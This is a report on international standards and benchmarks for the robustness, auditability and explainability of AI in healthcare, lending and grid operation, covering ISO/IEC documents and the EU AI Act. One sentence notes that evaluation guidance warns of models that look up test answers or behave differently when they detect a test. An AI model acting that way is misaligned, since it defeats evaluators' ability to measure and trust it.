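# International benchmarks for the robustness, auditability and explainability of AI in healthcare, finance and energy

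## What a shared benchmark would have to contain

Hospitals use artificial intelligence to read scans, lenders use it to decide on loan applications, and power companies are starting to use it to balance electricity networks. A benchmark is a fixed test for such systems, made up of a task, a data set or simulation, a scoring rule and a test procedure. Because these stay the same for every system, a buyer or regulator can compare the results.

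Three properties recur in proposals for common tests in these sectors. Robustness is how well an AI system keeps its performance when inputs or conditions differ from what was expected, by accident or by attack. Auditability is how far an independent party can check the system against set criteria by examining it and the records about it. Explainability is how far someone can give the reasons for the system's output in a form that a particular person can understand and use.

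As of December 2026, no single international benchmark covers all three properties in all three sectors. De Santis and Esposito, in *Towards Trustworthy AI in Critical Systems*, looked at fields such as healthcare, energy and mobility and found several frameworks but no consistent method for aligning them when assessing an actual system. Testing of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, is not much further along. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) that consistent practices for valid and reproducible testing "are only beginning to emerge".

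### Critical sectors and the case for common tests

The word "critical" comes from infrastructure law, which applies it first to services and only then to software. The EU directive on the resilience of critical entities defines an essential service as one that society's vital functions, the economy, public health and safety or the environment depend on, and critical infrastructure as any asset, network or system needed to provide that service. The US similarly considers a sector critical if losing its systems would gravely damage security, the economy or public health. *Critical Infrastructure Sectors*, a list from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, has sixteen entries, including energy, financial services and healthcare. *Cybersecurity of Critical Sectors*, from the EU cybersecurity agency ENISA, includes the same three.

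Whether an AI system needs testing depends on whether its failure could interrupt a critical service or harm the people who rely on it. Running in a critical sector does not by itself make a system dangerous, since a program that plans a hospital's canteen shifts can fail without hurting a patient. The EU directive also requires governments to consider how far each sector depends on the others, including across borders, which gives them a reason to look at sectors together. Hospitals and payment networks, for example, both need electricity.

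Much of the demand for common tests comes from trade. A company that sells the same diagnostic software in Brazil, Japan and Germany may have to prove the same property by a different method in each country. RAi UK's *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a white paper from Britain's academic programme on responsible AI, links the compliance burden on global organisations to diverging national policies and describes audits as costly, especially for smaller firms. The trade argument predates AI, and World Trade Organization (WTO) members spent a full day in March 2026 discussing how coherent testing opens markets, as Business and Maritime West Africa reported in *WTO TBT Members Mark Two Years of Verification Guidelines, Discuss Trade Concerns*. The WTO's *World Trade Report 2025* urged governments to cooperate to prevent digital regulation from fragmenting.

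Regulators can avoid duplicated testing more cheaply by agreeing to accept each other's results than by developing a common benchmark. But to compare suppliers, they need to run the same test on each system. If one firm reports 94% accuracy on scans from its partner hospitals and a rival reports that its model tolerates image noise, a regulator cannot rank the two, even if both firms are honest. The drawback of a shared test is that any flaw in it will mislead regulators in every country that uses it.

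### What the three properties mean in practice

In everyday work the properties look like this:

| | Robustness | Auditability | Explainability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | An X-ray reader still finds tuberculosis after the hospital replaces its scanner | An outside examiner can find out which model version read a given scan and what the doctor did next | The radiologist can see which part of the image led to the warning |
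| Lender | A credit model ranks applicants as well in a recession as in a boom | A supervisor can rerun last year's refused application on the same model and data | The applicant learns which facts counted against her |
| Grid operator | Switching advice stays safe when a storm cuts two lines and a sensor sends false readings | After a blackout, investigators can reconstruct what the software advised and when | The control-room operator can see which overload the advice would relieve, in time to refuse it |

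The usual definitions of robustness leave open what to test. A draft standard on neural networks from the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission (ISO/IEC, 2025) defines it as the ability to maintain performance "under any circumstances". NIST's *AI RMF 1.0*, a voluntary US framework for managing AI risk, uses the weaker phrase "under a variety of circumstances". No tester can try every circumstance, so somebody has to choose. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) divides that choice into robustness *of what*, meaning which aspect of performance must hold steady, and robustness *to what*, meaning which changes the system must withstand. For example, a tuberculosis clinic might care most about whether a system misses more cases when used with new scanners, while a bank might care about whether it still ranks applicants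 well when the economy changes.

Many failures in use come from distribution shift, a difference between the data that developers built a system on and the data it later receives. Even an ordinary change in the mix of patients can lower the accuracy of an unchanged model. Suppose a model reads 95% of men's scans correctly and 85% of women's. It scores 90% on a test with equal numbers of each, but 87% in a clinic where four in five patients are women. ISO/IEC give a similar example with male and female speakers. They also distinguish problems inside a system's intended domain from problems outside it. For speech software built for the German spoken in Germany, a bad microphone is an in-domain problem and Austrian German is an out-of-domain one.

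Auditability depends on the organisation as much as on the model, since a hospital that deletes its logs every month can make a good model unauditable. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) lists documentation, traceable data, access to logs and attributes of the model itself among the conditions for auditability.

An explainability test has to name the person the explanation should serve, because an account of a network's internal weights may help an engineer but be useless to a rejected loan applicant. NIST distinguishes explainability, *how* a system reached a decision, from interpretability, *why* it did so and what the output means to the user. A technical specification from ISO/IEC (2025), TS 6254, similarly relates explanation methods to the objectives of different stakeholders.

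A system can have one of these properties and lack another. Suppose a hospital uses a deep neural network to read X-rays and keeps every input, output and model version on file. An auditor can rerun old cases, count errors by age group and check the paperwork against the rules, and still not know why the network flagged a particular lung. Verma and colleagues therefore define auditability so that a system can be auditable whether or not it is explainable. Anyone can follow a lender's scorecard that adds points for income, years in a job and past repayments, but if a recession breaks the link between job tenure and repayment, it will score people inaccurately. And a supplier may sell a model that works reliably everywhere but keep no records that would let an outsider confirm it.

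Robustness, auditability and explainability interact. NIST says that explainable systems are easier to debug, monitor, document and audit, but that an organisation may have to trade predictive accuracy for interpretability. This is a reason to distrust any single combined score. An average would let strong robustness hide missing records, but NIST describes trustworthiness as "only as strong as its weakest characteristics".

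### Benchmark, metric, threshold, standard and audit

People often use these five words as if they were interchangeable. A tuberculosis detector that Tamponi and colleagues discuss helps to keep them apart. Its developers trained a neural network on chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen, China, then tested it on other Shenzhen images and on a US collection. Their metric, the quantity they calculated, was the AUROC: the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen diseased image a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Guesswork earns 0.5 and perfection earns 1. A simple robustness metric follows by subtraction:

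*D* = *M*(expected conditions) − *M*(changed conditions)

Here *M* is any measure of performance for which higher is better, and *D* is the drop.

To turn that study's experiment into a benchmark, someone would have to fix the images, the metric and the procedure so that other developers could test their own models in the same way. Setting a threshold is a further decision, for instance that a clinic may use a detector only if *D* stays below 0.05. That number depends on the consequences of a missed case and on how well the clinic would do without the software, so it can't be calculated from the images and the metric alone. NIST leaves both the choice of metrics and the threshold values to human judgement.

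A standard is a document in which a recognised body sets terms, methods or requirements, with or without a pass mark. The ISO/IEC draft requires developers to define robustness thresholds and justify them in their documentation, but it sets no universal figure. A supplier can therefore truthfully claim to have followed a standard without having met a common threshold.

In an audit, an independent party examines a system, and the organisation around it, against criteria fixed beforehand. A benchmark score may be part of the evidence, alongside logs, technical documents and interviews. Companies also audit themselves, but Verma and colleagues report that outsiders trust these internal audits less, partly because firms seldom share the results.

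### The seven parts, and how far each can travel

A full benchmark has seven parts. Some could serve many countries as they stand, and a smaller number could serve more than one industry.

| Part | What it settles | Between countries, in one sector | Between sectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property measured | What must hold steady, be checkable or be clear, and to whom | Yes | General definition only |
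| Data or simulator | The cases on which every system runs | Simulators easily; patient and customer records often not | No |
| Disturbances | The faults, shifts and attacks that testers apply | Mostly, with local additions | Broad categories only |
| Scoring rule | How outputs become a number | Yes | The form of the rule, such as a performance drop |
| Test procedure | Who runs the test, with which settings, how many times | Yes | Largely |
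| Reporting format | What a published result must state | Yes | Yes |
| Upkeep | Who replaces stale items and corrects errors | Yes, with one custodian | Working methods, but not content |

Tamponi and colleagues propose a similar division for robustness under the EU's AI Act. Horizontal standards, which apply to AI in every sector, would set out common principles and vocabulary, while documents for each domain would identify the risks that matter there and guide the choice of tests. On this view, the benchmark would not set thresholds, so two countries could reasonably run the same test with different pass marks.

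Defining the property is harder than it looks, because a test may not measure the property it is named after. Whether it does is called construct validity. For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks for language models. About 78% of the benchmark articles defined what the benchmark was meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were open to dispute, and only 53% of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity. These figures may not hold for tests of X-ray or grid software, though those tests can have the same flaws.

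Two checks can help show whether a benchmark measures the property it claims to measure. Convergent validity requires scores to agree with other tests of the same property, and discriminant validity requires that they not simply track tests of something else. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies both checks to fifty-six AI benchmarks. A robustness test, for example, might reward general accuracy instead of robustness. Repeating the test will not expose this problem because, as *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out, a benchmark can return the same score every time and still leave out much of what it claims to cover.

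Grid operators cannot cause blackouts to test software, so an energy benchmark needs a simulator, which countries can share as a file. Medical and credit records are harder to share because privacy law may prevent them from leaving the country. Each country could instead run the same test on its own records, but the results would then differ partly because the people in the records differ.

Keeping the test questions secret also matters, because a model that has already seen them in training will get an inflated score. In July 2026 NIST launched a programme that tests models on withheld data, starting with models that process both images and text, as PYMNTS reported in *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. But outsiders cannot easily judge the quality of questions they cannot see. A shared benchmark would probably need a trusted custodian to hold the questions, with a small sample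 made public for everyone else.

A shared benchmark would have to specify disturbances in as much detail as the data. The ISO/IEC draft calls for developers to describe the type, variability and intensity of each challenge, and to test meaningful combinations as well as single faults. Tamponi and colleagues show why a looser description fails even within one sector by comparing the tuberculosis detector with a kidney cancer classifier. Both were neural networks reading medical images, and both teams reported AUROC before and after the disturbance. But the kidney team used six kinds of deliberate attack, each at three strengths, while the tuberculosis team used a change of population. A 0.05 drop in AUROC in one experiment is therefore hardly comparable to the same drop in the other.

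Any useful robustness score has to show a model's starting level of performance next to how much it drops when conditions worsen. The drop alone can make a bad model look robust. A model that guesses at random shows no drop, and neither does one that gives every patient the same wrong answer.

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) offers the most detailed common guidance so far on test procedure. It was published by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union. It advises evaluators to judge every system's outputs by the same criteria, but lets them vary how they prompt a model if the aim is to find out the best it can do. It also advises them to record the model version, the provider, the version of the test code and all settings, since nobody can interpret the logs later without these,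 and to watch for models that search for the answers online or behave differently when something in the input suggests a test. The guidance covers only language models and automatic grading, though much of the record-keeping would also suit a credit model.

Reports need to state how uncertain their results are. Only 16% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These matter most when samples are small. A detector that finds 180 of 200 tuberculosis cases has a detection rate of 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 85% to 94%. A rival that detects 92% of another 200 cases may be no better, but a regulator couldn't tell that from the two percentages alone.

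Proposals for a shared benchmark most easily neglect upkeep. Models improve until they all score near the top and the test no longer separates them, scanners and lending rules change, and test questions leak. Tamponi and colleagues warn that benchmarks can become obsolete within months, and note that the AI Act encourages benchmarks without settling who should create or maintain them. They suggest a repository, run by the European standards organisations, to which developers could submit new methods between official revisions. That would make updates faster, but somebody would still have to pay for the work and decide when a new version has changed too much for its scores to be compared with old ones.

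### Who could supply the parts

Standards organisations such as ISO and IEC agree on definitions and methods through committees of national members, but they cannot require anyone to use them. Lawmakers can impose requirements, as the EU did in the AI Act, which makes robustness a legal duty for high-risk systems but leaves most of the measurement to others. Sector regulators such as medical-device authorities, bank supervisors and energy regulators know the consequences of failure in their own fields, so they are the natural choice to set thresholds. Government AI institutes have the technical staff to design tests and run them jointly, though their shared work has focused more on general-purpose models than on hospital or grid software. The United Nations has the widest membership, and through agencies such as the World Health Organization it can bring in governments that have no AI institute.

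## The ISO/IEC standards for robustness and explainability

Many of the internationally agreed methods for testing AI come from ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (usually shortened to SC 42), a joint committee of ISO and IEC. Since 2018 it has written documents on AI for use in any industry. The documents cover definitions, kinds of disturbance and test methods, but others have to supply the data and set the thresholds.

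There are still few documents on robustness to choose from. Mavroyiannos, Gurov and colleagues (2026) describe in *Review of EU and international standards* how GuardAI, an EU-funded project on AI in drones, vehicles and other safety-critical equipment, collected 886 standards from five committees. The project picked two for close study, both from ISO/IEC 24029, SC 42's series on the robustness of neural networks.

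### How a document gets through the committee

SC 42's members are national standards bodies, such as DIN in Germany and the Bureau of Indian Standards. About forty of them vote, and each has one vote, whatever the country's size. Hospitals, banks and software companies have no vote, though they can send experts through their national body. Liaison organisations such as the European Commission and Consumers International can contribute but not vote.

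The committee publishes three kinds of documents. A technical report gives information and cannot set requirements, so a simple majority of the members voting is enough to approve it. A technical specification can set requirements and needs a two-thirds majority, but ISO and IEC use it for subjects that are still developing or on which members cannot yet agree on a full standard. An international standard goes to a wider vote of national bodies, in which two-thirds of the committee's voting members must approve it and no more than a quarter of all votes may be against it.

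A full standard can easily take three years. ISO/IEC opened the project for Part 3 of the robustness series in August 2023 and did not register a draft for the main vote until December 2025. Part 2 went to its twelve-week vote in July 2022 (ISO, 2022) and was published in August 2023. Specifications are not always faster. ISO began one on checking AI systems, 42119-3, in November 2022 and was still seeking approval for a second draft in February 2026. This process is too slow for test questions that become outdated within months, so an ISO document is better suited to setting out a test method than the test itself.

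| Document | Kind | Subject | Latest listed status |
|---|---|---|---|
| TR 24029-1 | Report | Robustness of neural networks: overview | Published March 2021 |
| 24029-2 | Standard | Robustness: formal methods | Published August 2023 |
| 24029-3 | Standard | Robustness: statistical methods | Draft, main vote closed |
| TS 6254 | Specification | Explainability | Published 2025 |
| TR 42106 | Report | Benchmarking at different levels | Vote ended February 2026, in publication |
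| TS 42119-2 | Specification | Testing AI: overview | Published November 2025 |
| TS 42119-3 | Specification | Testing AI: verification and validation | Second draft, at approval stage since February 2026 |

### What statistical, formal and empirical tests can show

Part 1 of the robustness series (ISO, 2021) groups tests by the kind of evidence they give. Statistical methods measure performance on a sample of cases and show whether it reaches a target. Formal methods prove mathematically that a property holds for every input in a defined region. Empirical methods rely on trials and expert judgement, for example when a clinic uses an AI X-ray reader for three months and radiologists decide whether it behaved acceptably. A field trial like this is hard to repeat because another panel might decide differently, but it can reveal problems that nobody thought to include in the data set. Each method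 covers only part of robustness, so evaluators usually need more than one.

Part 3, which ISO/IEC list as under development, will hold the detailed rules for statistical testing. The draft includes the performance drop, *D*, and a more direct test, in which testers apply a disturbance to each case and count how often the system fails to respond as it should. The two measures can give different results. Suppose a system that labels X-rays either "healthy" or "diseased" misreads 10 scans out of 100. After someone adds noise to the images, it misreads 10 different ones. Accuracy is 90% both times, so the drop is zero, but the system has changed its answer for 20 scans.

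The test data can also make results misleading. Ideally, testers would have pairs of cases that differ only in the disturbance, such as scans of the same patient from an old machine and a new one, but they often have to compare two separate collections. ISO/IEC require the main difference between such collections to be the one under test, which is hard to guarantee when the images come from different hospitals with different patients.

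Robustness can also change after the tests. If a hospital moves a network to a chip that rounds numbers differently, some of the network's answers may change, so the draft recommends checking it again on the new hardware. The draft also requires regular tests on new data while the network is in use, at a frequency that depends on the risk. If the network keeps learning, each test must include both old and new data.

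Testing a sample of cases cannot rule out rare failures. If a system passes all of 3,000 independent tests, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its failure rate is still about 1 in 1,000. To find rarer failures, testers can use simulations to search for unusual cases, then compare the estimated probability of failure with a limit they set beforehand.

Formal methods can rule out failures, but only for a stated set of inputs. In Part 2, ISO (2023) describes how a developer expresses the network as a mathematical function, states the requirement in mathematical terms, and uses software to check whether the function meets it. The result is a proof, a counterexample or no conclusion. Most of these proofs are local. For example, a developer might prove that a network still recognises a car in one photograph after any rotation of up to five degrees, but the proof would not cover other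 photographs. A global proof covers every permitted input. It is harder to set up for images than for physical quantities, because a single pixel has no meaning of its own. Global proofs may therefore be better suited to software that reads voltages and power flows than to software that reads X-rays.

Part 2 also covers systems that act repeatedly, such as collision avoidance in aircraft. For these systems, the aim is to prove whether a series of actions could ever lead to a dangerous state. This requires a model of how the surroundings respond, and an error in that model can make the proof worthless.

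Network size is the main obstacle. Many networks consist of units that either pass a signal on or output zero, so with 50 units a checker may have to consider up to 2⁵⁰ combinations, about a million billion. Faster methods use approximations, but sometimes fail to prove a property that does hold. Transformers, the networks behind chatbots, are especially difficult to check because their self-attention layers let each part of an input affect how the network processes the others.

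### Robust accuracy and certified radius

Researchers often summarise these results with two numbers. Robust accuracy, written here as *RA*(ε), is the share of test cases that a system gets right and continues to get right under every change of size up to ε:

*RA*(ε) = (cases correct under every change up to ε) ÷ (all cases)

The draft of Part 3 measures the share of inputs that a system misclassifies when testers may change them by up to a fixed amount. Robust accuracy is the remaining share. Testers usually look for damaging changes with attack algorithms, but these can miss some, so attacks give only an upper limit on robust accuracy. Formal proofs give a lower limit. Suppose a detector reads 930 of 1,000 scans correctly, an attack flips 130 of those, and a formal method proves that 710 are safe. Robust accuracy is then between 71% and 80%, with 90 scans undecided.

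A certified radius is the largest change to a single case that has been proved not to flip the decision. The true distance to the nearest flip may be greater. Part 2 has a close equivalent in the question "what is the largest stable domain?"

With a linear score, the radius takes one line of arithmetic. Imagine a lender that calculates

*s* = 2*x*₁ − *x*₂ + 0.5*x*₃ − 6.3

where *x*₁ is income in tens of thousands of euros, *x*₂ is the number of missed payments and *x*₃ is years in the current job. The lender approves anyone who scores zero or more. An applicant with an income of €30,000, one missed payment and four years in her job scores 6 − 1 + 2 − 6.3 = 0.7, so her margin is 0.7.

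Now let each input change by at most ε. The worst case for her is that income and job tenure fall by ε while missed payments rise by ε. Her score then drops by 2ε + ε + 0.5ε = 3.5ε. The decision holds as long as 3.5ε is no more than 0.7, so the radius is 0.7 ÷ 3.5 = 0.2. At 0.15, she still has 0.175 points to spare in the worst case, and at 0.25 she can fall 0.175 below the line. For any linear score, the rule is

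radius = margin ÷ (|*w*₁| + |*w*₂| + …)

where the *w*s are the weights.

This calculation limits the change in each input separately. If it instead limited the straight-line distance between the old and new inputs, the divisor would be √(2² + 1² + 0.5²), or about 2.29, and the radius about 0.31. A buyer can therefore learn very little from a published radius unless the supplier states how it measured distance.

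### Why the permitted change has to come from the sector

For this applicant, a radius of 0.2 corresponds to €2,000 of income, about ten weeks in her job and a fifth of a missed payment. Missed payments come in whole numbers, so the proof, though correct, covers no possible change to that input. One more missed payment would lower her score to −0.3, and the lender would refuse her.

A developer can enlarge the radius without improving the model. If the lender records income in euros instead of tens of thousands of euros, the weight on income becomes 0.0002, the weights add up to 1.5002 and the radius rises to 0.47. Every decision stays the same, but the guarantee now covers a change of only 47 cents in the applicant's income.

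A change of 0.2 means something different again in other industries. On an X-ray with 256 shades of grey, scaled from 0 to 1, it is about 51 shades, which could hide a faint shadow on a lung. On a power network, where engineers express voltage as a fraction of its normal value, it is a 20% deviation, far more than operators usually accept.

Someone also has to decide which changes to the input should not affect the output. A slight turn of the patient's shoulders should not change an X-ray model's reading, but missed payments should affect a credit model's score. ISO recommends stability tests for regions of input in which the right answer is known to stay much the same. Defining those regions requires knowledge of the scanners, borrowers or sensors involved. For example, the Part 3 draft mentions power-line noise in heart traces as a disturbance to test. A hospital engineer can measure how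 strong that noise gets on a ward, but a general committee cannot take such measurements for every device and industry.

### Explainability in TS 6254

ISO/IEC TS 6254, SC 42's main document on explainability, is a guide to choosing methods. It starts from what different groups, such as developers, policymakers and end users, want to understand, and advises on which approaches suit those aims over a system's life. It sets no minimum quality for an explanation. *International Standards on AI*, an October 2026 list from the international organisation for legal metrology (OIML), includes TS 6254 among the further guidelines for AI.

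Some of its techniques estimate how much each input influenced an output. This is easy for the lender's linear score, where income added 6 points, job tenure added 2 and the missed payment took 1 away. A neural network's output is not a simple sum like this, so developers have to estimate each input's influence, and different methods can give different answers.

The robustness documents use these techniques to check whether a network reaches correct answers for valid reasons, for instance whether it recognised a vehicle by its wheels. Part 2 acknowledges that experts may disagree about the result, and that two networks can rely on very different inputs and both be acceptable. It suggests agreeing in advance on a way to settle disputes, such as a vote. The draft of Part 3 adds that each analysis is valid for only one input, and that generalising from it amplifies the biases of the people interpreting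 it. Two laboratories could follow the same guidance and reach opposite verdicts on a model, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants explainability scores to be comparable across countries.

### Benchmarking at different levels in TR 42106

ISO/IEC TR 42106 considers how demanding a benchmark should be for different systems. The final draft compares a company that estimates people's disposable income to choose advertisements with a bank that estimates it to decide on housing loans. The estimates may be similar, but an error does far more harm at the bank. The draft proposes setting levels of benchmarking according to a system's potential for harm, each with its own list of qualities to test and procedures to follow, so that developers of low-risk software have less to prove.

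The report also explains why existing metrics can mislead. Object detectors, for example, are often scored by an average over all kinds of object. In a driverless car, a good average could hide poor detection of pedestrians, who matter more than street signs. Medical classifiers are often scored by AUROC, which assumes that staff can follow up every warning. If a clinic can see only 10 of the 200 patients that a model flags, it needs to know how many of the top 10 are ill, and a higher AUROC does not guarantee that more of them will be.

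ISO found that the common metrics mostly measure whether a system performs its task correctly, while reliability, security and other qualities appear to lack measures of their own. A higher level of benchmarking is of limited use without agreed measures for the extra qualities it requires.

Assigning the levels is also difficult. The draft describes a German scheme with five classes, from systems with little or no potential for harm to systems that authorities should ban, but warns that a single scale can miss risks that vary in several ways. It also notes that people tend to underestimate unlikely events, so a system that could fail rarely but catastrophically might be put in too low a class. Because TR 42106 is a technical report, developers don't have to use its levels.

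### The newer testing standards

The ISO/IEC 42119 series covers the testing of AI systems in general, so it is broader than the robustness series. Part 2, a technical specification, adapts the ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119 software testing series to AI (ISO, 2025). Testers choose techniques based on a system's risks. A hospital and a grid operator can therefore plan tests in the same way, though they will choose different tests because their risks differ.

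Part 3 is about verification, which checks that developers built a system to its specification, and validation, which checks that it is fit for its intended use. ISO moved the second draft to the approval stage on 6 February 2026 (ISO, 2026). The draft covers simulation as well as formal methods, which should make it relevant to power networks.

### Should these standards set a pass mark?

SC 42's documents describe methods but set no score that a system must reach. ISO/IEC 24029-2, for example, describes how to attempt a proof but leaves others to decide how large the proven region must be. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance*, see a similar gap in laws, which often require an assessment without specifying the methods or benchmarks for it. They propose to fill it with successive layers of standards, assessment procedures, tools and certification, and they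 count ISO/IEC 24029-2 among the procedures. In their scheme, a procedure should also check whether a system meets established benchmarks.

This leaves suppliers a lot of room. Two makers of X-ray readers could both follow the draft of Part 3 while one allows a drop of 0.02 under heavy noise and the other a drop of 0.15 under faint noise. Developers must fix their threshold before the assessment, which should stop them from moving it after a bad result but doesn't prevent them from choosing a lenient one. A developer who sets no threshold at the outset can also set one during development, after seeing how well the model performs.

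SC 42 left such levels out on purpose. Mavroyiannos and colleagues note that the scope of TR 24028, the committee's overview of trustworthy AI, expressly excludes them. ISO explains in Part 1 of the robustness series that different organisations and situations need different goals. The lender's example supports this, because no committee could have judged whether 0.2 was enough without knowing what the inputs were. A universal pass mark strict enough for a cancer detector would burden harmless software, and one lenient enough for advertising would not protect patients. The draft of Part 3 also describes two methods that cannot support a pass mark, because testers should use them only to compare models with each other.

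This is a good argument against a single numerical threshold for all AI, but a weak one against a threshold for a specific use such as tuberculosis detection, where doctors know the harm a missed case causes and engineers can measure how scanners vary. SC 42 already has joint working groups with ISO's health informatics committee and with IEC specialists in functional safety, who could help it write documents that add sector-specific disturbances and thresholds to the general methods.

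Even without those partners, the committee could make results easier to compare by requiring every supplier to report robust accuracy at several sizes of input change, along with the units, distance measure and attacks used. A hospital could then apply its own threshold to each supplier's figures. The figures would still need to come from the same test, since Part 2 allows comparisons only between networks that perform the same task, on the same domain, with the same objective.

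Certification could also introduce thresholds. OIML reports that ISO/IEC 42007, a draft on designing conformity assessment schemes for AI, was open for comment until 3 November 2026. In the EU, following the robustness series brings no legal presumption of compliance. Mavroyiannos and colleagues list Parts 1 and 2 as optional under the AI Act, for which European committees are writing their own standards.

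## The EU AI Act and its missing measurements

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to be robust, to keep logs and to come with information that users can understand. It doesn't specify how to measure any of this. Lawmakers left that to European standards, most of which were still drafts in July 2026, when the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

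EU product law normally leaves technical detail to standards. The European Commission dates this approach to 1985, when EU legislation began to set only "essential requirements" for products. The AI Act extends the approach to properties that engineers are still learning to test.

### What Articles 12, 13 and 15 require

*Article 15*, as published online by the European Commission, requires systems to reach "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their life. The word "appropriate" appears six times in five paragraphs, but the article gives no figure for any level. Systems must also be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, for instance through backups or fail-safe plans.

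The article is more specific about systems that keep learning after they are sold. Their providers, the companies that develop them or sell them under their own name, must guard against feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. For example, if a lender retrains its credit model every month on its own borrowers, the new data leave out the applicants the model refused. The data therefore can't show which of those applicants would have repaid, and the model may keep refusing similar people.

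Article 15 treats resistance to deliberate attacks as part of cybersecurity, although engineers often treat it as part of robustness. If a laboratory tests an AI system that reads medical scans with both ordinary image noise and noise designed to fool it, the results relate to two separate legal requirements, which a single robustness score would mix together. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in the provisions on both.

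Providers must declare their system's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. The choice of metric can change which system looks better. In a hypothetical tuberculosis screening of 1,000 people, 20 are ill. A program that labels everyone healthy is right 980 times, an accuracy of 98%. A detector that finds 18 of the 20 but raises 49 false alarms is right only 949 times, or 94.9%. The Act calls for the "relevant" metrics, which ought to rule out the useless program's 98%, but it does not specify which metrics are relevant.

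Article 12 is the Act's main provision for auditability. It requires that high-risk systems be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, including events that help people identify risks and monitor the system in use. The Act specifies minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in a crowd. Those logs must record when the system was in use, which database it searched, which inputs led to a match and who checked the result. The Act sets no such minimum for AI that reads medical scans, assesses credit or helps run power grids.

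Providers and users must keep the logs they control for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose calls for it. A lender that kept its logs for only six months could not rerun an application it refused a year ago, though banking rules may require it to keep records for longer.

Article 13 requires that deployers, the organisations that use a system, be able to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must describe the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the provider tested for, and any foreseeable circumstances that could reduce them. For example, if the provider knows that a system for reading scans does worse on images from portable machines, a hospital should find this in the instructions.

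The instructions must also cover the system's ability to help explain its own output, but only "where applicable". The Act sets no test of whether an explanation works. One could give 30 radiologists the instructions and a set of outputs, some of them wrong, and count the errors they catch, but someone would still have to decide how many they must catch for the explanations to pass. Because Article 13 is written for the hospital or bank, a patient or loan applicant who wants an explanation has to rely on other rules.

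### How the high-risk rules reach health, credit and energy

The Act classifies AI systems as high-risk mainly through two annexes. Annex I lists existing product laws, including those on medical devices, and Annex III lists sensitive uses, including credit scoring and critical infrastructure.

| | Medical devices | Credit scoring | Energy supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as high-risk | AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, if device law requires an outside assessment | AI that evaluates the creditworthiness of individuals | AI safety components in the supply of electricity, gas or heating |
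| What falls outside | Devices that makers may assess entirely by themselves | Fraud detection, and loans to companies | Tools meant only to improve efficiency |
| Who assesses the system | Usually an outside body, under device law | The provider | The provider |
| Duties apply from | 2 August 2028 | 2 December 2027 | 2 December 2027 |

The same robustness test would therefore be used differently in each sector. The maker of an AI system that reads medical scans would show the results to an outside assessor. A lender that builds its own credit model would put them in its technical file, where nobody else might read them unless a regulator asked for them.

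Energy is the hardest of the three sectors to delimit. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, narrowed the definition of a safety component because the old one risked covering too much. A system now has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. Performance optimisation, automation and service efficiency don't count as safety functions on their own.

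Software that disconnects a power line before it overheats and starts a fire clearly has a safety function, but software that reroutes power to reduce losses may not, even if a bad recommendation could contribute to a blackout. Since the provider determines the intended purpose, similar grid software from two suppliers could be classified differently.

There is less room for this in credit. The Act exempts some Annex III systems that pose little risk, such as those that only do a narrow clerical task, but never systems that profile people.

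AI in medical devices could become subject to different rules from AI in finance and energy. The Omnibus allows the Commission to limit particular AI Act requirements where a product law in Annex I already gives equal protection. That would spare device makers some duplicate testing, but AI that reads medical scans might no longer have to meet the same robustness rule as a credit model.

### From a Commission request to a presumption of conformity

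A European standard has to go through several steps before it has legal effect under the Act.

1. The Commission sends the standards bodies a request. It made its first one for AI in May 2023, as the European Ombudsman, who handles complaints about EU institutions, records, and replaced it in 2025 to match the final Act. The ten subjects include logging, transparency, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.
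2. CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are national standards bodies, write a draft. They do this through JTC 21, a joint committee on AI that they set up in 2021. Experts join through their national body.
3. The draft goes to a public enquiry, in which anyone can comment through a national body. The members then normally hold a formal vote.
4. The Commission checks the finished standard against the Act and its own request. If satisfied, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal, which makes it a harmonised standard in the full legal sense.
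5. Providers that follow the cited standard gain a presumption of conformity with the requirements it covers.

The presumption moves the burden of proof to authorities, which, as the European Commission explains, then have to disprove compliance. If a hospital regulator doubted an AI scan reader whose maker had followed a cited robustness standard, the regulator would have to show that the product broke the law. If the standard let suppliers choose an easy test, any supplier that passed that test would get the same legal protection.

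The Commission has a checklist that should prevent this. A standard must be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests must be reproducible and allow objective verification. These requirements nearly describe a benchmark. When about a dozen officials applied the checklist to all the drafts in February 2025, they found problems with the level of technical detail and with how the standards fitted together.

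The Commission found ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI in an organisation, unsuitable for the Act's rules on quality management. One reason was that the Act and ISO define risk differently. The Act defines it as the combination of the probability and severity of harm, while ISO's management standards define it more broadly as the effect of uncertainty. A company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in Japan or Brazil therefore gains no presumption of conformity from it in the EU.

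Standards remain voluntary, so a provider can show compliance in some other way. If the standards are inadequate, the Commission can write "common specifications" under Article 41. In February 2026 it was not planning to, though it said it might issue guidance to fill the gaps.

### Where the standards stand

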